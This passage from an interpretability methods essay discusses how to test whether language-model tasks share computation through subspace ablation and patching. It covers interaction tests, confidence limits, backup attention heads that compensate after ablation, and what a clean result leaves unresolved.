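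The result should also hold at several tolerances for the overlap, such as 10, 20 and 30 degrees. If two matched directions are 20 degrees apart, deleting the direction midway between them removes 97% of the squared length of each (cos² 10° ≈ 0.97). At 60 degrees, the cutoff that Sharma and colleagues used, it removes only 75%. The A-only and B-only groups should exclude what remains of the two directions, because both remainders lie along the same line. If D starts to fail as the tolerance increases, the wider overlap probably includes background directions.

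### Testing the difference directly

Separate significance tests for A and D can't show that an ablation affects them differently. Suppose the shared ablation costs A 1.0 and D 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.4. The loss on A is significant by the usual standard and the loss on D isn't. But the difference between them is only 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.57 if the two estimates are independent, so there is little evidence that the ablation harms A more. The right test is for an interaction between ablation and task:

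interaction = (A's shared loss − A's control loss) − (D's shared loss − D's control loss).

The mistake is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles and found that 79 used separate tests for such a comparison, while 78 used the correct test. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* later found that only 29% of the relevant studies tested the interaction.

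A non-significant loss on D also doesn't show that the ablation had little effect on D. Researchers should set a limit on the loss beforehand, say 0.5, and check that the whole confidence interval is below it. Prompts written from the same template are not independent, so using many of them can make the interval misleadingly narrow. Gupta and colleagues' 2,000 test prompts came from 30 templates, and they resampled whole templates to calculate their intervals. Those intervals still don't account for variation between separately trained models.

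### When the rest of the model compensates

An ablation can miss a shared computation because other parts of the model make up for the loss. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads normally copy the right name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When Gong and colleagues removed these heads, the right name's lead over the other name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the three heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

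Testing parts one at a time in the intact model can't reliably identify backups, since an inactive backup looks the same as an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effects grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing the 16 matched sets instead of the main heads gave an average of 0.40, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

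If A and B survive the shared ablation, researchers could do the same with subspaces by estimating them again in the ablated model and deleting any directions that have become more important. If A and B then fail while D survives, the first result was probably a false negative.

Such searches don't always find a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed four models' circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched the remaining connections for new circuits. These recovered almost none of the original performance. But according to the paper, the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

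How much a model compensates for an ablation may depend on its size. Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead had fallen by 0.5. The rest of the 410-million-parameter model made up for the entire loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. A negative result may therefore be less trustworthy in a small model, although this evidence comes mainly from one task.

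Gupta and colleagues also prevented much of the compensation by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. In the smallest model, removing a direct contribution of about 0.8 raised the lead by 0.07 when the heads could respond, but lowered it by 0.73 when they were held fixed. In the largest model, removing a contribution of 0.85 lowered the lead by 0.58 when the heads could respond and by 1.02 when they were held fixed. The 1.02 drop is larger than the contribution removed, so it also includes indirect effects of holding the heads fixed.

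Researchers disagree about how compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe backups that become important only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active and normally reduce support for the answer, but do so less when the signal they counteract weakens. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. In both accounts, the loss after an ablation can understate what the deleted directions contributed.

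The next layer can also reduce the effect of an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, even without an ablation. They cancel less when the previous layer writes less. Suppose one layer adds 10 along a shared direction and the next removes 30% of it, leaving 7. If an ablation halves the 10, the next layer removes 1.5 and leaves 3.5, so the ablation lowers the final value by 3.5 instead of 5. Ablating at several layers would show how much the result depends on this. Deleting the directions at every later layer would also stop the model from writing them again, but it would probably do more general damage.

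Compensation can make background directions look as if they carry shared computation. If the model has a backup for these directions on D but not on A, B or C, ablating them will impair A, B and C but not D. Testing several versions of D makes this mistake less likely.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the shared ablation harms A, B and C but does not harm several versions of D, and patching changes "Rome" to "Tokyo". This would be good evidence that A and B can use the same value, encoded in the same way, provided the patch didn't work through a route that is normally inactive. But the model might still compute that value separately for each task, with some heads working out the country for language questions and others for capital questions, and both groups encoding the result in the same way. Researchers would have to ablate the components that write to the shared directions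 to find out whether both tasks depend on the same ones.

A failed patch does not rule out shared computation either. One mechanism can serve two tasks that use different labels for its inputs and outputs, and a patch between those tasks would fail. A single adder might work this way in the arithmetic networks that learned two languages.

The test is least informative about very general computations. For example, the model may have to compute what kind of answer a prompt requires before it can do A, B, C or D, and perhaps before it can continue most ordinary text. Deleting the result of that computation would harm performance on every task, as would deleting background directions.

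Patching could still help if researchers can guess what the directions represent. For example, if the directions encode that the answer should be a language, copying their values from A into B should change "Rome" to "Italian". That change would show that the directions carry particular information, unlike a constant background. But if nearly every task needs that information, whether it counts as background or shared computation depends partly on how those terms are defined.
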